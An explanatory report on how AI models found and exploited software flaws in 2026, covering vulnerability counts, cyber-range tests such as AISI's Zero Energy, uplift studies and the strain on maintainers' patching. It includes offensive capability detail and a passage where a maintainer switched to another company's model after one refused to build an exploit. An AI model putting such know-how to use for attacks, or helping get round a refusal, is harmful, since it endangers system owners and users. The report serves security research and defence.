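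OpenAI published comparable results in June. Its models found 34 flaws in the FreeBSD operating system and a 23-year-old one in OpenBSD, according to The Hacker News (2026). They also found five exploitable flaws in Chrome and more than ten in the engine behind Safari, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Two days before Pwn2Own, a contest in which people demonstrate attacks on popular software, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw found with GPT-5.5. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. They probably withdrew because of the patch, which would mean that human researchers had found the same flaw on their own.

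The strongest result so far is on the Linux kernel, where OpenAI ran a group of agents on an unreleased model in mid-October 2026 (OpenAI, *A thousand fewer paths to root*). *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (Markovic, 2026) gives the numbers for each stage. The first agents picked out the roughly 7% of the code that matters for security and that ordinary users can reach. Others searched this part and listed 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. A third set tried to trigger each one on isolated machines and succeeded with 1,724. Further agents built exploits and grouped those that shared a cause, which left 948 distinct flaws that would each give an ordinary user full control of the machine. An attacker would first need some access to that machine, so these flaws alone don't let anyone in from the internet. But 948 is a much better supported number than Anthropic's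 "thousands", because each flaw has a working exploit.

### What small models can find

Days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE argued that much cheaper models could do much of the same work. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the firm tested eight small or inexpensive models on flaws from Anthropic's announcement. AISLE gave each model the flawed function, already isolated from the rest of its project, often with a hint such as to consider what happens when numbers wrap around. The model had to answer in one attempt, without using tools or running code.

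One test used a 17-year-old flaw that makes FreeBSD copy up to 400 bytes from the network into a space with room for 96. All eight models spotted it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models process). The models differed sharply on the OpenBSD flaw. After a reader objected that a useful tool must also recognise safe code, Fort gave most of the models the repaired FreeBSD function.

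| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Called the repaired code safe | Explained the OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | Yes | 3 of 3 runs | Fully |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | Mostly |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | The crash, but not how to cause it |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 0 of 3 | The crash, but ruled out the real cause |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | In fragments |
| GPT-OSS-20b | Yes | 0 of 3 | No |
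| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | No |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | No, called the code secure |

Fort also tried over 25 models on a short piece of Java that looks vulnerable but discards the user's input. Several small models correctly judged it safe, while many larger and more expensive ones wrongly flagged it. Fort concludes that models' security ability is uneven and that the system around a model matters more than the model itself.

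In a real search, nobody has already picked out the right function for the model. A commenter in the discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* compared the difference to finding a needle in a haystack versus finding one next to two pieces of straw. Fort accepts that the results are an upper limit on what these models would do alone, but replies that any good system narrows the search before asking a model whether the code is vulnerable. Anthropic's system does give each agent one file to focus on, but a file is much larger than a function, and the agents had no hint about the kind of mistake to look for.

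False alarms are a bigger problem for AISLE's argument. Six models each reviewed the repaired code three times, and they wrongly called it flawed in 12 of the 18 runs. In a project with 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, a model that found all ten but also flagged two-thirds of the safe ones would produce about 6,670 reports, of which one in 667 would be right. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower, since the repaired function still looks a lot like the flawed one. Yet even at 1%, false alarms would outnumber real flaws by ten to one. GPT-OSS-120b judged the repaired code correctly all three times, but a model that was wrong half the time would do the same one time in eight.

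The test shows that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws when given the relevant code, but not that they could have found those flaws themselves. AISLE has better evidence from its OpenSSL work, in which it searched an entire library with models from several companies, months before Mythos Preview appeared.

The Decoder reported on AISLE's test and a second replication, and noted that neither settled whether Mythos Preview was better at building exploits. Anthropic came closest to replying in May, when Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model could find complex flaws, but that its ability to turn them into complete attacks had concerned them most. This leaves much of AISLE's point about discovery unrefuted.

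The number of false alarms that reach a human depends heavily on the checks available. AddressSanitizer confirmed all 112 Firefox bugs. OpenAI's agents could reproduce about 75% of their candidate Linux flaws. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

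### A break or a steep trend

These are old flaws that people made without AI, but being able to find them so quickly and cheaply may be new.

The counts from IAPS rose from one flaw in late 2024 to over 500 by February 2026. They doubled about nine times in sixteen months, or once every seven to eight weeks. Two more months at that pace would give about 1,100, and Anthropic reported "thousands" in April, most of them still unconfirmed. This is a little above the trend but hardly a break from it. The counts also depend on how much money companies spend on searching, so they are a poor measure of ability.

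Anthropic's comparison of its models on the same task is more useful. It ran each model once on about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash the model could cause. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest grades, two to four times as many as Opus 4.6, depending on how the older model's results are counted. It also exploited flaws to take complete control of the program, the most severe grade, in ten cases, which Opus 4.6 never did. Epoch AI, a research group, distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them and calls Mythos Preview a major advance in exploiting them.

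Broader counts are less reliable. *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a social media post estimating that 3% of all critical flaws ever recorded became known in a single month, but the post gives no method. Chainguard, a company that sells secured versions of open-source software, has collected more than 40,000 AI findings across over 500 projects. The company says in *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) that a large share affect only old versions, and that developers had already fixed the first fifty it published. These flaws still matter because the old versions are in use, but not all of them are new discoveries.

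The published costs cover different things, so they don't form a trend. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, or a few hundred dollars per finding. OpenAI spent $1,279 on each Linux flaw, including an exploit and a proposed patch. DARPA notes that companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for a flaw. At AI prices, a small firm or a criminal group could afford a serious search of almost any shared component.

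There is better evidence that AI has removed a limit on attackers. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a journalist with no coding experience used two free models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress add-on used by more than 40,000 websites. Such add-ons are much easier targets than OpenSSL, but until recently this journalist could not have found a flaw in either. For experts, the limit was time. Less than a year and a half after Heelan's 10,000 lines of code, OpenAI's agents covered nearly 3 million lines in half a day, though they divided the work among many copies.

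Keeping source code secret has also become a weaker defence. It used to make searching for flaws much harder, because people are slow to reconstruct code from a finished program. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct the code and then search it, and they report that it found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems.

Nobody knows how many flaws are left, but one experiment allows a guess. The security company Echo had three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai, search the same three open-source projects. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that checking reduced the models' 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

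Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from how often they catch the same fish twice, and the same method can estimate how many issues the models missed. Suppose there are N issues and each model independently has a chance p of finding any one of them. The expected number of issues found by exactly one model is 3Np(1−p)², and the expected number found by exactly two is 3Np²(1−p). Setting these equal to the observed 100 and 20 gives p = 1/6 and N = 288. The expected number found by all three is then 1.3, close to the actual count of 1. On these assumptions, the three models together missed about 167 issues, more than they found. The true number is higher if some issues are easy for every model, and lower if each model is good at finding a different kind.

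If the estimate is roughly right, a maintainer who fixes every flaw one model finds has fixed about a sixth of the total. An attacker with a different model could still use most of the flaws that model finds.

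## Building attacks and breaking into test networks

A single flaw seldom gives an attacker much, because modern systems have several layers of protection. A web browser, for example, runs the code from each web page in a sandbox, an enclosed area with few permissions. An attacker who takes control of that code needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and perhaps a third, in the operating system, to control the whole machine. In a company's network, the attacker must then get from that machine to a more valuable one, for instance by finding a password that works on both.

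Such chains are fragile. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, the whole chain works only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A patch for any one of the flaws can also break a chain. Few people have the skill to build one, which has protected many systems with known weaknesses.

There were too few attackers to exploit even the easy targets. Sanabria (2026), in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, describes the 2016 breach of the taxi company Uber. Two criminals used a script to test leaked passwords and found over 100,000 that still gave access to private code. They attacked Uber because it had the most popular website on their list, and they used only one other set of login details before their arrest. According to Sanabria, 99.997% of the working passwords went unused.

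### Exploiting flaws in Firefox

Anthropic has tested exploit-building separately from discovery. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs programs from web pages, and Mozilla had fixed them in the next version. Anthropic then had the model try to turn these flaws into working exploits. Carlini and colleagues report that it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview built a working exploit 181 times. In another 29 attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, which hold the values in use. That control is usually a large step towards a full exploit.

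The models attacked the engine in a test program that lacked the browser's sandbox. In a real attack, these exploits would have given control of one web page's code, and the attacker would have needed at least one more flaw to get further. The 181 successes are successful attempts rather than separate flaws, and many may have relied on the same few flaws. But both models faced the same simplified target, so the simplification doesn't explain the difference between their results.

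In a separate case, Mythos Preview combined four flaws into an attack that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It could not build a working exploit for a flaw in the software that keeps cloud customers' machines apart. In September, SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had broken out of a browser sandbox in the company's tests, and had separately chained several flaws to take full control of a hardened operating system. We can't infer from these individual successes how often a model would succeed.

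Astra's benchmark scores suggest that it often fails to exploit new flaws. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. It scored 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, or Astra's training data may have included exploits for the older ones. Either way, the 39% score is the better indication of how well it could exploit a newly published flaw.

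### The AI Security Institute's ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built to test attackers or defenders safely. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an AI agent a starting point and a final goal, and the agent has to plan and carry out the attack by itself. It completes the range only if it reaches that goal. AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, short puzzles in which the solver breaks into one system to find hidden text. No model could solve the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Ranges are harder because the agent has to link many such steps across several machines.

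One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Models got further when they could process more text, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

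AISI had built a weak route into this network for models to find. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and AISI did not penalize models for actions that would have set off alarms. It therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that the model already had access to.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the test did not show what it could do with the equipment. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed both ranges. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family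 of models.

The institute then spent five months on a much harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, gives the first results. This time AISI planted no weak route. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the security company SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC helped review its design. The network has separate sections for office work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, the machines sign or encrypt their internal traffic, and every machine runs software that looks for attacks.

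Each agent started on a machine connected to the network, with no password for the company's systems. It had to gain administrator control of the research section's Windows machines and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password. AISI gave it no other guidance.

| Range | Model | Results published | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
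| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

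An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. Its median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve attempts are enough to show that the successes were not lucky guesses, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would succeed twelve times in a row only about once in twenty tries.

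Zorz adds that the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. By contrast, the models tested ten months before in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which were available by the end of January, consistently failed capture-the-flag challenges that needed long planning. When something went wrong, they typically could not correct it or change their approach.

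GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never completed Zero Energy, although AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different instructions might have helped. A test that counts only complete attacks can turn a gradual improvement in ability into a sudden jump in results, so going from no successes to success on every attempt in a few months may not mean that ability jumped. If an attack has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes about 1% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it completes 67%. This threshold effect applies to real attacks too, because an attacker who fails at the last step usually gets nothing.

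*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, shows a steadier gain between the same two generations on real software and hardware, using challenges at several levels of difficulty. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges at the highest level. So GPT-6 Astra is much better than its predecessor, but its perfect score on Zero Energy does not mean it can break into every system.

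### What a network without defenders leaves out

NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out on the same day as the Zero Energy results, and its title sums up one reading of them, in which a skill barrier that had lasted for decades fell within months. The main objection, which AISI itself had raised in April, is that a test without defenders measures only how weak the network is.

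The concern about weak networks does not apply to Zero Energy, because its protections follow good practice and the models had to find a way through that nobody had left for them. This result also supports OpenAI's rating of the models as "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, or that can build zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help.

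The test machines ran security software, but no person or AI investigated its alerts or tried to stop an attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access.

A US government exercise shows how much defenders can matter. The cybersecurity agency CISA had its staff attack a water operator and a government services body at the same time, and published the results in August 2026. At the water operator, defenders caught the first malicious file and disconnected the affected machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). At the government body, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded, even as the testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed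 them.

Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails*, reports that the water operator stopped the intrusion from going further. But IntelFusions reports that the testers eventually took control of the Windows network at both organisations, so reacting quickly may not have been enough.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted over 15 hours. A team as quick as the water operator's would have had many chances to interrupt it, while the government body might have missed it. A range without defenders may be fairly realistic for organisations that ignore their alerts. A model that succeeds three times in ten is good enough for an attacker who can easily keep trying, but not if each failure alerts defenders.

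A misconfigured router also let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs therefore tested how well the models could take over a network from a foothold, not whether they could gain one. AISI plans to test the two separately in the next version.

Other differences from a real company are harder to weigh. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it did not work well on simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. Both made the attack easier. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real employees, so an attacker had less to search through but fewer ways in and nobody to trick into opening a harmful attachment.

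AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, so the results show what the models are capable of, not what any customer could get them to do. OpenAI reports that with safeguards on, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures don't translate directly into a rate of successful attacks, because an attacker can rephrase a refused request but also needs the model to cooperate through many steps while the company watches for suspicious accounts.

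### How fast the tasks are getting longer

Researchers track progress with a model's cyber time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that the model can complete with a given reliability. AISI sets the reliability at 80% and allows 2.5 million tokens per task. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

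In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months, which is growth by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Lyptus Research, a safety research company, tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, or a factor of 4.3 a year. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the doubling time since 2019 was longer, at 9.8 months.

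Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted. Doubling every 4.7 months from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes, the time horizon would have reached about 50 minutes in May 2026. But by then Mythos Preview had completed all six tasks that AISI rated at eight hours or more, every time it tried. This is the best evidence so far that AI's cyber abilities have broken a measured trend, although it depends on only six tasks, and few people had been timed on them. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI could not tell how much further the models' abilities went, or whether the results marked a one-off jump or a faster trend.

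Zero Energy doesn't resolve this either. The institute considers it significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so the December result can't be plotted on the curve.

### How much AI helps people

The research institute RAND tested whether AI lets people with little skill carry out cyberattacks that only experts could before. It gave half of its participants access to models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and compared the two halves at several levels of skill. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that AI mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed any of three full attacks.

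In the 2025 research, both novices and technically trained people struggled with the harder capture-the-flag challenges, even with eight hours and a chatbot. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security expertise can now solve all of them with an AI agent. A chatbot explains the next step, but the user still has to carry it out and diagnose any errors, whereas an agent does both. RAND cautions that these challenges have no defenders, so they don't show how much AI helps defense.

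In one case, engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a way to run code on another machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, June 2026) reported that a beginner had breached 14 companies with AI agents.

The best controlled study tested people who already had some experience. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use an AI agent running a DeepSeek model. All 40 had eight hours to attack identical networks.

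Everyone got into the outer part of the network. Of the 20 people with AI, 13 also reached the internal part, compared with 3 of the 20 without it. People with AI found 15.3 security problems on average, compared with 5.6 for those without it, though the highest score went to someone working without AI. The same agent working alone found 22 problems but never reached the internal network. People mattered in this study because they could redirect the agent when it got stuck, whereas the models in Zero Energy redirected themselves.

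Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not and found that AI mainly helped teams that were already skilled. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (SecurityBrief, 2026) reports that experienced teams became much more productive, while less skilled teams had weaker results. Because this was a competition rather than an experiment, the teams that used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways. The comparison also predates Mythos Preview. But as late as August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that teams with AI were faster, while the best human team still solved more challenges.

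AI has helped beginners do work that used to require training, but in the published comparisons the best human experts could still outperform people using AI. For most systems, the beginners matter more. The criminals in the Uber case already had far more ways into companies than they could use. An agent that followed up each one for a few dollars would have put the other companies on their list at risk too.

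## Repairing software faster than it can be attacked

An AI model can now find a serious flaw for a few hundred dollars. Someone then has to confirm the flaw, repair it without breaking other programs, and get the repair onto every machine that runs the software. People still do much of this work, so faster discovery makes computers safer only if defenders finish before attackers have an exploit.

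### From private report to installed patch

One flaw in the programming language OCaml took two months to get from discovery to a patch that maintainers had reviewed, according to OCaml security announcements (2026). The finders emailed leading maintainers on 5 November 2025, the day after the discovery, and got no answer. They reported the flaw again on GitHub, the project's code-hosting site, and on 11 November an email to the project's security list brought a request for details. The first patch was not ready until 16 December, when two-thirds of the two months had passed. Fuzzing found further problems the next day, and the final version took until Christmas Eve. Maintainers reviewed it on 2 January and then measured its effect on speed.

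Maintainers first triage each report, deciding whether it describes a real vulnerability and how urgent it is. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes this process for PHP. A team member reads each report, tries to reproduce the problem, and checks it against a written policy on what counts as a vulnerability. Many reports don't explain what an attacker would gain, which determines the severity. An AI model helps the team trace a claimed attack through PHP's code and spot reports that share a cause, but a person makes every decision. Ruling out a false report from an AI tool takes as long as confirming a real one.

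Repairing a flaw can be harder than diagnosing it when thousands of programs depend on the code, since any of them may rely on the behaviour that has to change. Repairs take time even in small projects. Willison (2026), who develops the database-publishing tool Datasette, audited it with three AI models and then spent almost a week fixing the flaws with a colleague. For most flaws, one person wrote a test that exposed the problem and the other wrote the repair, so that both had looked at it.

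The flaw also needs a CVE identifier, because many organisations use scanners that compare their installed software with the CVE catalogue. GitHub assigns these identifiers for many open-source projects. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. In a comment quoted by Willison, he said GitHub used to take two or three days to assign an identifier and now takes three to four weeks. He therefore publishes fixes before they have one, and meanwhile a scanner may not warn users who still run the old version. PHP assigns its own identifiers and avoids this queue.

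In coordinated disclosure, the period of secrecy before the patch is called an embargo. Maintainers can use this time to warn the companies that package their software, such as the makers of Linux distributions, so that users can get the fix on the day it becomes public. But each company they warn could leak details of the flaw.

After a patch is released, the people who run the machines have to do the remaining work. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reported that when PHP issued emergency patches in October 2026, operators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had arrived. ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026) reported that, a day later, some organisations may still have been waiting for the patch for their particular software, and that they also had to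 test that it worked.

### What a patch gives away

Attackers have long compared the patched and unpatched versions of a program, because the changed lines point to the flaw. With open-source software, they may not have to wait for the release, since maintainers often discuss a proposed fix in public first. Working back from a fix to an exploit used to take a skilled person days or longer, which gave owners some time to patch. AESI's *AI*, a briefing for utilities, cites a July 2026 report of an attacker who built a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed and aimed it at government customers.

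Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a maintainer of OCaml, found that an attacker may need much less than a finished patch. In August 2026 he was repairing a path traversal flaw in cohttp, an OCaml library for web servers. Such a flaw lets an attacker read files outside the public part of a site by adding symbols that mean "go up one folder" to a web address.

Madhavapeddy privately received a report of a flaw that an AI model had found. Before fixing it, he told his own AI agent only to look at how the library handled file paths, with no description of the flaw or line number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Zehn Minuten vom Patch zum Angriff* that the agent found several related problems and built a working exploit against a test server in under a minute. Willison adds that Madhavapeddy had to switch to a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, because Anthropic's Claude Fable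 refused the task. One company's safeguards offer little protection against an attacker who can use another company's model.

Madhavapeddy then posted the proposed fix publicly for review. About ten minutes later, his own web server began receiving requests containing the pattern the fix was meant to block. In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) concludes that embargoes no longer give maintainers time. He writes that a release within a week or two is normally reasonable.

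The experiment with the agent is better evidence than the server logs. Automated scanners have tried path traversal on websites for decades, so the requests on one server could have been a coincidence. The experiment is easy to repeat, but it tested one of the simplest kinds of flaw, and a similar hint might not be enough for an agent to exploit an obscure memory error. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, nevertheless took the main point to be that a rumour can now be enough for an agent to find an exploit.

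An embargo can also fail without a leak if somebody else finds the same flaw. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley wrote to the oss-sec mailing list that he was tempted to treat every flaw found with a language model as trivially discoverable by others and stop keeping such flaws secret (Openwall, 2026). A reply objected that how easily others can find a flaw depends on what it took to find it the first time. If a small model can find a flaw on a home computer, others can easily find it too, but that may not be true of a flaw that took Anthropic a very expensive search.

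Echo's experiment with three models supports the objection, since only 21 of the 121 issues were found by more than one model. On those figures, secrecy still protects most AI-found flaws from someone who runs one other model once. It offers less protection against attackers who run several models repeatedly, and they would search hardest for the most serious flaws.

Some fixes are public for a long time and never reach users. Developers usually first repair the newest version of their code, which few people run, and then copy the repair into the more widely used releases, a step called backporting. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) is an interview with a researcher at Orca Security who looks for fixes that maintainers failed to backport. Most of these maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and the public record of the change often included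 the security advisory's number.

Nisimi blames missing backports on the manual work involved. Only the maintainers know which releases they still support, and small teams tend to concentrate on new features. Some projects had set up a label to start backports automatically, but nobody used it. He scanned the internet for missing backports and says he found thousands, though an attacker could probably use fewer. Bressers notes that finding them by reading change histories used to be very hard and is now very easy.

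Maintainers could respond by writing and reviewing patches in private and publishing them only with the finished release. But they would lose the outside reviewers Madhavapeddy hoped to attract, making a faulty repair more likely. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has proposed a five-stage procedure for flaws found by AI, in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

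### When reports arrive faster than people can handle them

Delays grow well before reports outnumber what a maintainer can handle. Suppose that a maintainer can handle 5 reports a week, and that both the arrival of reports and the time each one takes vary at random. The average time from a report's arrival until the maintainer has dealt with it is then 1/(c − a) weeks, where c is the number of reports the maintainer can handle in a week and a is the number that arrive. These numbers are illustrative:

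| Reports arriving per week | Average time to clear a report | Average number of open reports |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 week | 4 |
| 4.5 | 2 weeks | 9 |
| 4.9 | 10 weeks | 49 |
| 8 | No stable average | Grows by 3 a week |

Increasing the number of reports from 4 to 4.9 a week, a rise of less than a quarter, makes the average delay ten times longer. Reports tend to arrive in bunches, and the maintainer can't save the spare hours of a quiet week for a busy one. At 4 reports a week, a fifth of the maintainer's time is free, so they soon catch up after a busy period, but at 4.9 only a fiftieth is free and catching up takes months. At 8 reports a week they never catch up, and after a year the backlog is 156 reports.

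AI can also increase the number of reports a maintainer can handle. If it doubled the maintainer's capacity to 10 a week and 8 arrived each week, each report would take half a week on average, which is less time than before the number of reports increased. So the delay depends on whether AI speeds up maintainers' work as much as the arrival of reports. For PHP, a person still has to try to reproduce every problem and write or review every patch, which limits how much the tools can help.

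According to Daubois, PHP's team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and 14 October 2026 and closed another 106 reports as invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce. That is about eight reports a week, or slightly more if some CVEs combined several reports. About one in eight led to a CVE, and the team still had a backlog. A good filter would help PHP a lot, because most of the reports the team closes do not need a security patch.

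Filtering would help rclone less. Craig-Wood said in August that the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the previous month. About 75% of them contained something that needed attention, so a maintainer in this position needs more hours or more help with repairs.

Checking findings before sending them can cut the load on maintainers. In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, the 99 checked reports come to 16 or 17 for each of the six projects. Those would take the maintainer in the example more than three weeks, even if nothing else arrived. Sending 2,000 of the raw findings unchecked would have meant over 330 per project, or more than a year's work. Checking made the load manageable, but two large companies did that work, and most finders of flaws could not match it.

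Microsoft's monthly updates show that a company with many engineers can increase its repair capacity. AESI reports that Microsoft published a record 622 CVEs in July 2026, and that the company and outside analysts linked the growing numbers to AI tools. *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (Krebs, 2026) links to a report that Microsoft's October release fixed more than 1,400, over twice July's number. Microsoft combines many fixes into each update, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate patches. But an update that changes more code is more likely to break something, which gives cautious customers a reason to test it for longer.

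### Exploitation was already getting faster

AESI reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, found that 28.96% of the CVEs newly exploited in 2025 were exploited on or before the day they were published. Even owners who patched these flaws on publication day might have been too late, but prompt patching could still have prevented the first attack on the rest.

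VulnCheck put the share at about 27% for 2023 and 24% for 2024. The 2025 share is only about two percentage points above the one for 2023, when AI models could not build serious exploits. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measured the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw, relative to the release of its patch. It fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Most of the 63 days had therefore gone before AI could have contributed much.

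These data end before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so they don't cover any effect the latest models have had on the trend. Future figures could also be distorted by delays in publishing CVEs. If GitHub takes three weeks longer to issue a CVE while the fix is already public, attackers have three more weeks to exploit the flaw before the official publication date. The share of flaws exploited by that date would rise even if attackers worked no faster.

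### The PHP emergency of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the PHP project released patches for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a web server without a password. Most websites run on PHP, so a very large number of machines were at risk.

Both flaws concerned what PHP does when a request fails. The first involved PHP's limit on how much memory each request may use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP left half-built data behind and later treated it as valid. In one common set-up, an attacker could trigger this before any of the website's own code ran, so a login page was no protection. In the second flaw, PHP kept the address of memory from an earlier request, so a later request could use that memory after PHP had released it for other purposes.

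Researchers had known about problems of this kind for 22 years. Calif, one of the security firms that found the 2026 flaws, traces the idea to Stefan Esser, who in 2004 discovered the first remotely exploitable flaw in PHP's memory limit. Calif says Esser considered his exploit too dangerous to publish, and two commercial firms later developed their own. In 2020 someone reported that very long variables could exhaust PHP's memory and prevent it from deleting temporary files. The problem seemed harmless, and little came of the report. Wiz dates the two flaws fixed in October back decades. They affected PHP 5.4 and all later versions.

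The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains why the developers had not fixed the first flaw sooner. In 2024, the foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, arranged the language's first outside security audit in years. David (2026) stresses in *Check Your PHP Version* that the audit report did not mention the flaw. A developer noticed the first signs of it while fixing a different problem that the auditors had found.

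The security team suspected an exploit might be possible, but nobody could find one. The team drafted several repairs, each with a drawback. One would have stopped existing programs from working, another would have given attackers a new way to crash PHP, and another required changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus, feared choosing wrongly, and had few people who knew that part of the code well enough. Work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

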